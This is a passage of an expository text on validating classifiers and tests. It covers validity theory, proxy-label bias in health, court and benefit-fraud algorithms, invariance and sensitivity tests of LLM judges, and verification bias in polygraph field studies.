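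Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives a more recent example that concerns symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listened and how organised they were. Averaging the correlations in the published table gives:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same rater, different symptoms | 0.64 |
| Different raters, same symptom | 0.42 |
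| Different raters, different symptoms | 0.40 |

A mother's rating of how well her child listens predicts the teacher's rating of how organised the child is almost as well as it predicts the teacher's rating of listening. Schimmack reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two symptoms after allowing for error. Although the raters agree with each other, their ratings do not distinguish the two symptoms.

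Methods are rarely completely independent. A questionnaire and an interview both depend on what people say about themselves, so someone who exaggerates problems may do so in both. Campbell and Fiske point out that the matrix can still be useful. If the questionnaire and interview effects in the depression example correlated at 0.4, all the correlations between the two methods would rise by 0.14. The correlation would be 0.56 for the same trait and 0.35 for different traits, so the gap would still be 0.21.

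That works only if the overlap affects both traits equally. Suppose some people are ashamed of depression but not of anxiety, and deny being depressed both on paper and in person. The two depression measures would then agree partly because both measure willingness to admit depression, and in the matrix this would look like agreement about depression itself. The survey of Maryland graduates had the same weakness, because many of them hid a bad grade however the question was asked. A third method that didn't rely on the person's own account, such as a relative's report, would be more informative than another questionnaire.

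### Reliability and validity

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They see these as the two ends of a scale. Giving the same questionnaire twice is near the reliability end, and comparing a questionnaire with a relative's report is closer to the validity end.

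A reliable test can be useless, as in Schimmack's example of using hair length to measure intelligence. Researchers could measure hair very consistently and repeatedly confirm that women have longer hair than men, but they would learn nothing about whether women are more intelligent. In the depression example, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, but only 36% of the variation in its scores comes from depression. Asking one language model to judge the same answer ten times, as in the studies of agreement, also mostly measures reliability.

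Very high reliability can result from measuring too little. A questionnaire that asks about sadness ten times in slightly different words will be more consistent than one that also asks about sleep, appetite and concentration, but it will cover less of what doctors mean by depression.

### What it means for a test to be valid

Psychologists disagree about what "valid" means. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree and can change as evidence accumulates. Messick describes two main threats to it. A test may leave out part of the construct, as when a depression questionnaire asks only about sadness, or it may include something irrelevant, as when a history test requires advanced reading skills.

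Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. According to *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013), the developer first sets out the chain of inferences from the scores to a conclusion or decision, then examines each inference and the plausible alternatives. In one example, Kane identified seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. The procedure can miss problems if the list of assumptions is incomplete. Messick noticed that Kane's list did not cover the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another.

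On this view, the same scores can be valid for one purpose but not another. Using Lavender's scores to decide whose file an analyst should read first requires only that high scorers are more likely than others to be operatives. Using them to decide whom to attack requires far more, including a precise definition of "operative" and good evidence about each person.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can meet this definition whether or not anyone has evidence that it does. A correlation between the scores and the attribute, however high, is not enough. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but reading better does not make children's feet grow,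 so shoe size is not a valid measure of reading ability.

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh object to Messick and Kane partly over language. They argue that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid adds nothing to calling it true. Their deeper objection is to treating validity as a judgement about evidence. Suppose that in 1900 the best available evidence suggested that handwriting reveals honesty, and that later studies showed that it does not. If validity depends on the evidence, the handwriting test was valid in 1900 and became invalid later, although neither the test nor human nature had changed.

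Messick accepts that validity changes in this way and calls it an evolving property. A defender can add that an employer in 1900 had to act on the evidence available then, since nobody can check the truth except through evidence. This is a good account of what the employer should have done, but the employer wanted to know whether handwriting reveals honesty, and the evidence mattered only because it bore on that question.

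Some critics also complain that Messick overloads the concept of validity by including the social consequences of testing. Messick replies that testing has always involved value judgements, as in labels such as "intelligence". A bad consequence counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a fault in the test. A mathematics test is at fault if its long-winded questions cause pupils who read poorly to be denied a place. Whether it is fair to deny pupils a place because they are weak at mathematics is a question of policy.

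The causal definition does not provide a way to check whether a test is valid, because nobody can observe whether the attribute exists or affects the scores. The attribute may also not exist in the required sense. Some psychologists, including Borsboom, have suggested treating psychological attributes as networks of directly connected symptoms. Sleeplessness might cause fatigue and fatigue might cause low mood, with no underlying condition that produces all three. If so, a questionnaire could record the symptoms accurately, but there would be no separate depression for it to measure. Schimmack objects that such networks treat people's answers as perfect measures of the symptoms, and the ratings of children's attention show that they are not.

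Borsboom and his co-authors answer the first problem by separating validity from validation, much as one separates truth from verification, since a claim can be true before anyone knows how to check it. They add that their definition does guide research, toward studying how the attribute affects the scores and away from collecting correlations with other attributes. They also argue that a definition of validity ought to rule out measuring attributes that don't exist.

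Borsboom and colleagues concede in *Validity and Truth* that whether a test measures something depends partly on which theory of measurement one adopts. Under the strictest theory they consider, almost no psychological test measures anything, while under one reading of another theory, every test perfectly measures its own average score. They find no compelling argument for any of these theories, so even the causal definition depends on a choice among them.

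The other difficulty is that the definition does not state how much of the variation the attribute must cause. In the town, joining the armed group leads people to phone its members. Read literally, the definition would therefore make the contact-based classifier valid for membership, although 310 of the 400 people it flags are not members. One can consistently separate whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so, but how well it does so matters more to the people flagged.

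The two sides recommend some of the same research. Messick suggests that studying the processes behind people's answers may provide the most illuminating evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl also list such studies. For a classifier, this would mean finding out why members of the target category behave as they do and whether that behaviour affects the scores. A developer can use the causal definition to identify what they are assuming, and Kane's procedure to find the other assumptions that a particular decision requires.

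### How psychologists have validated their tests

Schimmack argues that psychologists widely cite Cronbach and Meehl but rarely do what they asked. Many articles simply state that a measure is valid. A 2017 review by Flake, Pek and Hehman found that reliability was often the only evidence researchers offered. According to Schimmack, nobody has quantified the construct validity of the most widely used measure of self-esteem, a ten-item scale from 1965. Researchers have also continued to use tests of "implicit" self-esteem, which are meant to detect attitudes people do not report, although a 2000 study found that these tests agreed poorly with each other.

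Schimmack's article is a commentary with no new data. The few studies that have measured validity by several methods suggest that only about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales reflects the intended attribute. If 40% of the variation in a depression questionnaire reflects depression, a classifier trained to reproduce the questionnaire's scores, even if it did so perfectly, would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with depression itself.

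Estimating these percentages requires at least three methods. With two, a correlation of 0.40 could mean that both methods correlate at 0.63 with the trait, or that one is perfect and the other correlates at only 0.40. With three methods whose errors are independent, the share of the first method's variation that reflects the trait is

$$v_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}},$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second methods, and so on. If the three correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the share is 49%. The formula has the same form as the one for estimating judges' accuracy from their covariances, and it has the same weaknesses: shared errors distort the estimate, and what the methods have in common may not be the intended trait.

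Schimmack recommends structural equation models, which use equations to link hidden attributes to one another and to test scores. Kane objects that most areas of research lack a strong enough theory for this. Schimmack replies that industrial psychologists have managed with quite rudimentary theories. Marsh and several colleagues, who have proposed an updated version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, report that software often fails to reach a stable solution when fitting such models, and that researchers disagree about which model to use.

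The whole approach suffers from a shortage of theory. Hathcoat reports fairly wide agreement that nobody in education or the social sciences has ever found a nomological net of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Researchers have instead collected loosely connected correlations, a practice Cronbach later called "weak" validation. If the theory is only that depression goes with other bad things, a correlation with almost any misfortune will seem to support a depression test.

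One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples shows the danger of explaining results after the fact. Psychologists developed the Pd scale, part of a personality questionnaire, from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and nurses whose supervisors said they were not shy. Cronbach and Meehl regard this variety as support for the scale, because they think clinicians who know it would have predicted the results. But a reader could probably invent a link between psychopathy and surgeons, salesmen or poets too. The evidence would be more convincing if clinicians had written down predictions beforehand for a list of groups, including some that turned out to have low scores, and somebody had counted how often they were right.

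The value of a successful prediction as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed if the test measured something else. Suppose a psychologist thinks a new test is equally likely to measure depression or general unhappiness. The psychologist predicts that people with high scores will sleep badly. This prediction has a 90% chance of success if the test measures depression and an 80% chance if it measures unhappiness. Eight independent successes with these chances would raise the odds in favour of depression only from 1 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. Now suppose the psychologist instead predicts that scores will stay high after people's circumstances improve, and that the chances of success are 80% if the test measures depression and 20% if it measures unhappiness. One success would raise the odds to 4 to 1, and one failure would lower them to 1 to 4.

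## Testing whether a classifier predicts something else

A developer can name a category that a classifier might have learned by mistake, then look for a result that would differ if it had learned the intended one. Developers have often skipped this test, and outsiders have found the mistake only after the classifier was in use.

### Health costs, arrests and claim errors

American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that was supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, but predicted what each patient's care would cost. The health system spends less on Black patients, who have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues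 estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, another proxy for need. They could not have found it by testing the scores against later costs.

Courts have a similar problem when they use arrests as a proxy for reoffending. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, points out that police enforce the law more intensively in some places than in others. Suppose that 20% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but the police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates will be 10% and 5%, so a classifier trained on arrests will predict twice the risk for defendants from the first district.

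The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks for benefit fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. Coston writes that the department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy for fraud, although many inaccuracies are honest mistakes. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the department justified using an algorithm to check all Housing Benefit claimants by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. That figure is the algorithm's precision for wrong payments, and its precision for fraud may have been much lower.

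The department uses a different proxy for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral by the model as correct if a member of staff then refuses the payment. A separate DWP technical record with the same title describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent.

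Staff do not see the model's scores, and the department mixes in some requests that the model rated low risk. A blind check like this would have been useful for Lavender. Staff refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample, so the model predicts refusals. It is less clear whether it predicts fraud, since staff might refuse an honest applicant who lacks the right documents and pay a skilled fraudster.

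The ratio of 2.9 does not give the precision either. If staff refused 5% of the random sample, they would refuse only 14.5% of flagged requests. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter from the department saying that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. But the department withholds figures on how much it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out what share of flagged requests that was.

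The fairness assessment compares groups of applicants:

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that staff refuse a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers it a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, so it plans to retrain the model because of the first two rows but is satisfied with the last two. This rule is hard to defend, because if a high score meant the same thing for everyone, staff would refuse flagged requests at roughly the same rate in every group, and the last column would be close to 1. The figure for couples is therefore the most worrying, since staff refuse their flagged requests only a quarter as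 often as those of single people.

The 0.97 for non-UK nationals is reassuring only if staff treat everyone alike. If they are quicker to doubt foreign documents, their refusals will seem to confirm the model's predictions. IMA (2026), a report by the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, says the department gave an assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model can predict nationality from other features.

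Sometimes the simplest remedy is to change the classifier's stated target. The Department for Work and Pensions says in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that its Targeted Case Reviews check claims "at risk of being incorrect". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model to choose claims for these reviews. Whether a claim contains an error is a reasonable label for that purpose, as long as nobody later describes the people selected as suspected fraudsters.

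### A test that a classifier can fail

Coston proposes a statistical test that developers could run before a classifier goes into use. The developer first names a permissible proxy, which is an outcome that serves as an imperfect but reasonable stand-in for the target category. The developer also names an impermissible proxy, which is an outcome the classifier should not be predicting because that would be unfair or because it is a different category. For a classifier meant to detect depression, a clinician's diagnosis might be permissible and chronic pain impermissible.

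The classifier may predict chronic pain to some extent even if it works properly, because the two often occur together. Coston therefore requires only that it predict the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. Unlike Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the test needs just one measure of the rival category. It has four steps:

1. On a set of held-out cases, the developer fits a separate S-shaped curve for each outcome, which converts the classifier's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
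2. On new cases, the developer calculates a loss for each outcome. One common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. For each case, the developer ranks the losses from lowest to highest, and then averages the impermissible proxy's rank over all cases.
4. The developer shuffles the losses within each case many times to see how high that average rank could be by chance.

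Here is how the second and third steps might work for one law student, with race as the impermissible proxy:

| Outcome | Probability from the calibrated score | Loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is white | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Passes the bar exam | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Has good grades overall | 0.62 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Has good first-year grades | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 |

All four outcomes were true of this student, and the score predicted race best. If there is only one permissible proxy, the developer skips the ranking and tests whether the impermissible proxy's loss tends to be higher than the permissible proxy's.

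The test returns "discriminant" if the impermissible proxy's losses are clearly higher. A classifier that predicts all the outcomes equally well should get this verdict at most 5% of the time. "Indiscriminant" means only that the test found no clear difference, perhaps because the sample was too small. Suppose half of all classifiers are sound, and in a small sample the test returns "discriminant" for 30% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. A "discriminant" verdict then raises the probability that a classifier is sound from 50% to 86%, but an "indiscriminant" verdict lowers it only to 42%.

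### What happened with law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on three models that used law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. A developer might worry that an ordinary model predicts gender or race, so Coston trained one ordinary model, one that hides race and one that hides gender. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam.

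The ordinary model and the one trained to hide gender both passed the test for gender. In the ordinary model, gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. Neither model that Coston tested for race passed, not even the one trained to hide it. In the ordinary model, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

Calibration changed the result for race. Without it, both models would have passed, because a score near 0.5 predicts race poorly when 93% of students are white. Calibration does not completely remove this effect of base rates, although Coston argues that it does and that it leaves only what the score reveals about each outcome. If a score revealed nothing about these outcomes, calibration would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of good first-year grades. The loss would be 0.07 for a white student's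 race and 0.69 for any student's first-year grades. As long as fewer than 93% of students passed the bar exam, race would still be the best-predicted outcome for about 93% of them.

The ordinary model's AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, is better evidence against it. The AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for overall grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. The case against the model trained to hide race is weaker, because its predictions correlated less with race (0.10) than with the permissible proxies (0.14 to 0.21).

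A classifier can also pass this test only because the base rates differ. Suppose a score is unrelated to arrest, which happens to 2% of people, but predicts gender correctly 90% of the time. After calibration, the average loss is 0.10 for arrest and 0.33 for gender, so the classifier would pass. It would be fairer to compare how much the score reduces each loss relative to predicting from the base rate alone. In this example, the score cuts the loss for gender by about half and does not reduce the loss for arrest.

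A test based on average rank can also pass a classifier that fails Coston's definition, which requires the classifier to predict every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. If race ranked third of four for every student, its average rank would be 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance, so the classifier would pass despite predicting race better than one of the permissible proxies.

Coston also tested COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, using data from Broward County in Florida. Rearrest within two years was the permissible proxy, and being under 25 and being Black were the impermissible ones. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. COMPAS did not pass for age or race, though it came very close for race (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). The age result is hard to interpret because of the base-rate problem. Even among the highest-scoring tenth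 of defendants, only a third were under 25, so the loss for age would tend to be low anyway.

Coston points out a different limitation. If COMPAS had passed the test for race, that would have shown only that it predicts rearrest better than it predicts race. Rearrest might still be a poor proxy for crime. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail, a problem the next section covers.

The developer also has to think of the rival category in order to test for it. In the town with the armed group, an agency could use payment records as the permissible proxy and frequent contact with members as the impermissible one. The classifier flags exactly the 400 people with frequent contact, so it predicts contact perfectly and would fail the test. But an agency that tested only for age and gender would not find this out.

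Coston advises developers who get an "indiscriminant" verdict to collect more data and, if the verdict persists, to reconsider the task and the proxies. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the test less reliable, because each new attempt is another chance of a false pass. Across 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is 64%.

### Stating how a proxy relates to its target

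The test assumes that the permissible proxies reflect the target category better than the impermissible one does. Guerdan and colleagues, who separated the measurement step from the prediction step, offer a way to make such assumptions explicit. They draw a causal diagram of the target outcome, the proxy, past decisions about each case, the features available to the model, and information that only the human decision-makers had. An arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. The diagram helps to identify five sources of bias:

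- **Measurement error:** the proxy differs systematically from the target, as health costs differ from health needs.
- **Intervention effects:** the decision changes the outcome. Treatment can improve a patient's health while raising costs, so the target and the proxy may even move in opposite directions.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome is on record only after certain decisions.
- **Selection bias:** past decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are therefore over-represented among the recorded outcomes.
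- **Confounding:** something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a test result that only the doctor saw.

Measurement error can occur in any task. The other four matter only when the decision affects the outcome, so they do not arise in estimating the calories in a meal.

In DWP's advances model, the proxy label is a staff decision, so whatever influences staff, including any prejudice, also influences the label. Requests that nobody referred to staff have no comparable decision on record. According to the technical record, the model's target comes from "historic Advances outcome data", so the model may have been trained on labels with both problems.

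A diagram shows what evidence to look for, but it is not itself evidence that an assumption is true. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores based on costs with signs of illness. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest calculating how much error in the proxy would overturn a conclusion. In the example with two districts, arrests are twice as common in the first. If the police there might be twice as likely to catch an offender, we cannot conclude from the records that its residents reoffend more.

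Researchers can also test a method on artificial data in which the true outcome is known. This can show whether the method works under a chosen pattern of errors, but the real errors may follow a different pattern.

Researchers rarely examine these problems when they study how people use predictions. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions people made with a model's help. Of these, 66 were designed as if the proxy were the target, people and the model had the same information, and decisions did not affect outcomes.

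### Editing a case to see whether the verdict changes

Developers who can alter the cases can run another kind of test. Researchers have used it on LLM judges, whose consistency is much easier to measure than their validity. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts; 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, so a developer who used it to rate the judge would mostly be measuring the set of answers.

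Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property unchanged and change its verdict when an edit changes that property. They call the share of the first kind of edit after which the verdict stays the same "invariance", and the share of the second kind after which it changes "sensitivity". This differs from the usual meaning of sensitivity, which is the share of actual positives that a classifier flags.

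Both figures are needed. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and these values are reversed for a judge that changes its verdict after every edit.

The property in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Take the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with mild arthritis." Removing "mild" widens the claim's scope, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" strengthens the claim. Moving "in adults with mild arthritis" to the start of the sentence changes neither its scope nor its strength. The researchers made all three kinds of edit and had seven language models grade the claims. For each model, they then chose a cut-off that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher.

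On average, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was only 0.319. The results varied by type of edit:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Widening the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
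| Reordering the sentence | No | 8.4% |
| Changing the style | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | No | 2.9% |

All seven models detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength (38.3% versus 26.2% on average). According to the paper's abstract, prompting a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but the researchers had not yet measured this.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. The models were mostly their developers' smaller or cheaper ones, so the averages may not apply to the best judges. Some models used so few different grades that the researchers had little choice of cut-off. One had only two possible cut-offs and ended up with an invariance of 0.979, stricter than the experiment required, which may have lowered its sensitivity.

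### Labels inherited from how an item was produced

Other researchers may have missed this weakness because of the labels they use to test judges. Many labels record how somebody produced an item rather than what a reader thought of it. For example, a developer might ask a program for a careful summary and a careless one, then label the careful one as better. The label may well be right, but if careful summaries are also longer, a judge can score well just by choosing the longer one.

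Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in each pair from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was made | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was made | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was made | 62.4% |
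| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| A set about overstated scientific claims | How the pair was made | 99.6% |

The paper summarises the first four results as 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure for pairs because its ratings are of single answers.

To prevent a bias towards long answers, RewardBench made the preferred answer no longer than the other. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench presented each pair in three styles, which made style a less useful clue than in RewardBench.

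Surface features can't explain everything, because a judge that is right on 90% of MT-Bench pairs must be using more than the features that give 67%. Inherited labels can't be the whole problem either, since the human votes in MT-Bench were easier to predict than the inherited labels in the other three public sets. People may like longer answers, or the longer answers may be better. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how much less often a surface-only program agrees with the labels than people do. If people agreed with 80% of the labels and the program with 67%, only 13 percentage points would be left in which a judge's accuracy could be evidence that it used more than surface features.

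### Who decides what an edit changes

Tests based on edits still depend on someone deciding which edits change the property. If they wrongly decide that an edit changes it, a judge that correctly ignores the edit will look insensitive to the property. If a language model makes the decision, the experiment may only show whether two models make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues address this by using different model families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, and by leaving the final decision to people. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the edited one. Any two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs on average. A majority confirmed that 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim did change it, and the researchers used only those 246.

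They had also decided in advance to exclude any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. This removed two of the five types of harmless edit (padding a sentence with extra words and adding detail). In one batch of 46 such pairs, one annotator thought that 32 of the edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions had not specified whether describing something more precisely means claiming more about it, and the annotators disagreed.

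This is a good answer to the worry about models judging models. Comparing two nearly identical sentences is also easier than deciding whether either one overstates its evidence. But the test still relies on human judgement, and three people can make the same mistake. Excluding the disputed edits also made the judges look better, because earlier studies had found that length sways them. Chen and colleagues accept that the true invariance could be lower than 0.945. They also accept that sensitivity could be higher than 0.319, since some confirmed edits may not have changed the correct verdict, and a judge might notice a change too small to alter its grade.

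The method works for overstated claims because editing a text can change whether it overstates its evidence. It is harder to apply to membership of an armed group. Adding calls to a phone record does not make the phone's owner a member, yet the classifier may be right to respond to the edit, because extra calls to members are evidence of membership. To test sensitivity, the developer would need records of the same people from before and after a known joining date.

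## Validating on the cases where the truth comes out

Sometimes the true label of a case becomes known after a classifier has classified it, for example when a suspect confesses, a surgeon finds a tumour, or police seize a membership list. The most common way to validate a classifier for a hidden category is to collect such cases and count how many it got right. The labels may be excellent, but the cases are rarely a random sample of the population, and the classifier's own output has often helped to reveal the true label.

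Verification bias is the error that arises when the chance of learning a case's true label depends on the classifier's output, or on something linked to that output. For example, doctors usually order an invasive test only for patients whose simpler test was positive, so they seldom find the sick patients whom the simpler test missed. The army's spot check of Lavender was an extreme example, because staff checked only people it had flagged.

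### Confessions and the polygraph

The longest dispute about verification bias concerns the polygraph. *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) describes the control question test, the type of polygraph test that police use most. An examiner records a suspect's blood pressure, breathing and sweating while asking two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the crime, such as "Did you stab John?", and control questions are about minor misdeeds that nearly everyone has committed, such as lying to somebody in authority. Suspects who react more strongly to the relevant questions fail the test.

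To measure the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty. Most field studies have relied on confessions, counting the person who confessed as guilty and any other suspects in the case as innocent. But police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence, and they then interrogate the people who fail, so most of the confessions follow failed tests.

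Suppose 100 guilty people take a test that catches half of them at random. Of the 50 who fail, 20 confess under interrogation, and nobody who passes confesses. A researcher who collects the confirmed cases will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, and will calculate the test's sensitivity as 100% when it is actually 50%.

The same process can make a worthless test look perfect on innocent people too. Honts and Thurber (2019), in the American Polygraph Association's journal *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, quote and dispute a thought experiment that Iacono published in 1991. In it, there are 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the polygraph is no better than a coin flip. Police test the guilty suspect first in half the cases, and they test the second suspect only if the first one passes. A fifth of the guilty suspects who fail confess, and nobody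 else does.

The guilty suspect fails in 200 of the 400 cases where police test him first. In the other 400 cases, police test the innocent suspect first. He passes in 200 of them, and the guilty suspect then fails in 100 of those. Guilty suspects therefore fail 300 times in total, and 60 of them confess. In 20 of the 60 cases confirmed by confession, police had also tested the innocent suspect, who must have passed. A field study would contain 60 guilty people who all failed and 20 innocent people who all passed.

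Researchers usually ask another examiner to rescore the charts without knowing who confessed. This stops the confession from influencing the score, but it doesn't recover the missing cases. Iacono reports a reliability of 0.93 for 267 rescored charts, so the second examiner will nearly always reach the same verdict as the first.

In reality, some people confess after passing. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example that allows for this. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the test, so its true sensitivity is 67%. Later, 30% of those who failed and 10% of those who passed confess, which is 60 and 10 people. Sensitivity calculated from the confessed cases alone is therefore 86% (60 of 70). At the same confession rates, a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to be 92%.

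A short formula covers all these examples. Let $s$ be the true sensitivity and $s'$ the apparent one, and suppose that guilty people who fail are $r$ times as likely to have their guilt confirmed as guilty people who pass. Then

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = r\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Suppose a field study reports a sensitivity of 90%. The true sensitivity depends on $r$:

| How many times likelier confirmation is after a failed test | True sensitivity |
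|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 31% |

Anyone who takes the 90% at face value is assuming that $r$ is 1. Nobody can calculate $r$ from the confirmed cases, because it depends on how many guilty people were never found out.

### The National Research Council's review and the defenders' reply

A National Research Council committee found 194 studies of the polygraph and judged only 57 sound and detailed enough to use. It summarised them with an accuracy index equivalent to the AUC. The median was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 in seven sets of field data covering 582 tests. The committee concluded that, for people untrained in beating the test, polygraph tests about a specific incident perform "well above chance, though well below perfection". It believed that both laboratory and field studies overstate accuracy in practice, but it had too little evidence to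 estimate by how much.

In a laboratory, researchers know who is lying because they have told some volunteers to commit a mock crime. But the volunteers have little to lose and take the test soon afterwards. Researchers therefore have to choose between certain labels for artificial lies and doubtful labels for real ones. People who test deception detectors for AI systems face the same choice.

Iacono knew of only one field study that had tried to avoid the bias, one he and Christopher Patrick carried out with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They selected cases in which nobody had confessed after the test, then searched the police files for later confessions. The polygraph was right about only 57% of the suspects those confessions cleared. Even that may be too high, because police mostly kept investigating when the test had not pointed strongly to guilt, so an innocent person who clearly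 failed was less likely to be cleared. The researchers could not estimate accuracy for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped looking for evidence once a suspect had failed the test.

Honts and Thurber reply that the thought experiment is unrealistic because police often test the remaining suspects after one fails, guilty people who pass sometimes confess later as part of a plea bargain, and investigators find other evidence. These are good reasons to think that $r$ is smaller than Iacono's example implies, but the Council's example already includes confessions by people who passed. Honts and Thurber also point out that no study has found that the polygraph performs only at chance. But the thought experiment shows that a study based on confessions could report high accuracy even for a worthless test, and this holds whether or not the polygraph is worthless.

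Their stronger arguments use data. They argue that if confessions inflated the field results, field studies should report much higher accuracy than laboratory studies. In a later analysis of 138 data sets, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) measured accuracy by the correlation between guilt and the test's verdict. It averaged 0.76 in the field and 0.64 in the laboratory. Honts and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger motivation of real suspects, but verification bias would also make accuracy look higher in the field. They acknowledge as a weakness that nearly all the field studies use the same method, identifying the guilty from confessions.

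Another check is to compare guilty people who confessed with those whom police caught in other ways. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, did this with US Army records and found no significant difference between the two groups' polygraph results. But police may search harder for fingerprints or witnesses after a suspect fails the polygraph, so who gets caught in other ways may depend on the polygraph too, which would weaken this evidence. The comparison also leaves out guilty people whom nobody caught.

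Two field studies avoided relying on confessions by testing people in pairs. When two people contradict each other about an event, normally one of them is lying. If each test is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, one person will pass and the other fail in 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), so researchers can calculate the accuracy from the share of split results. According to Honts and colleagues, the two studies gave correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, similar to other field studies. Like other estimates based on agreement, this one depends on errors being independent. An examiner who knows that the first person failed may expect the second to pass, which would produce more split results without making the test more accurate.

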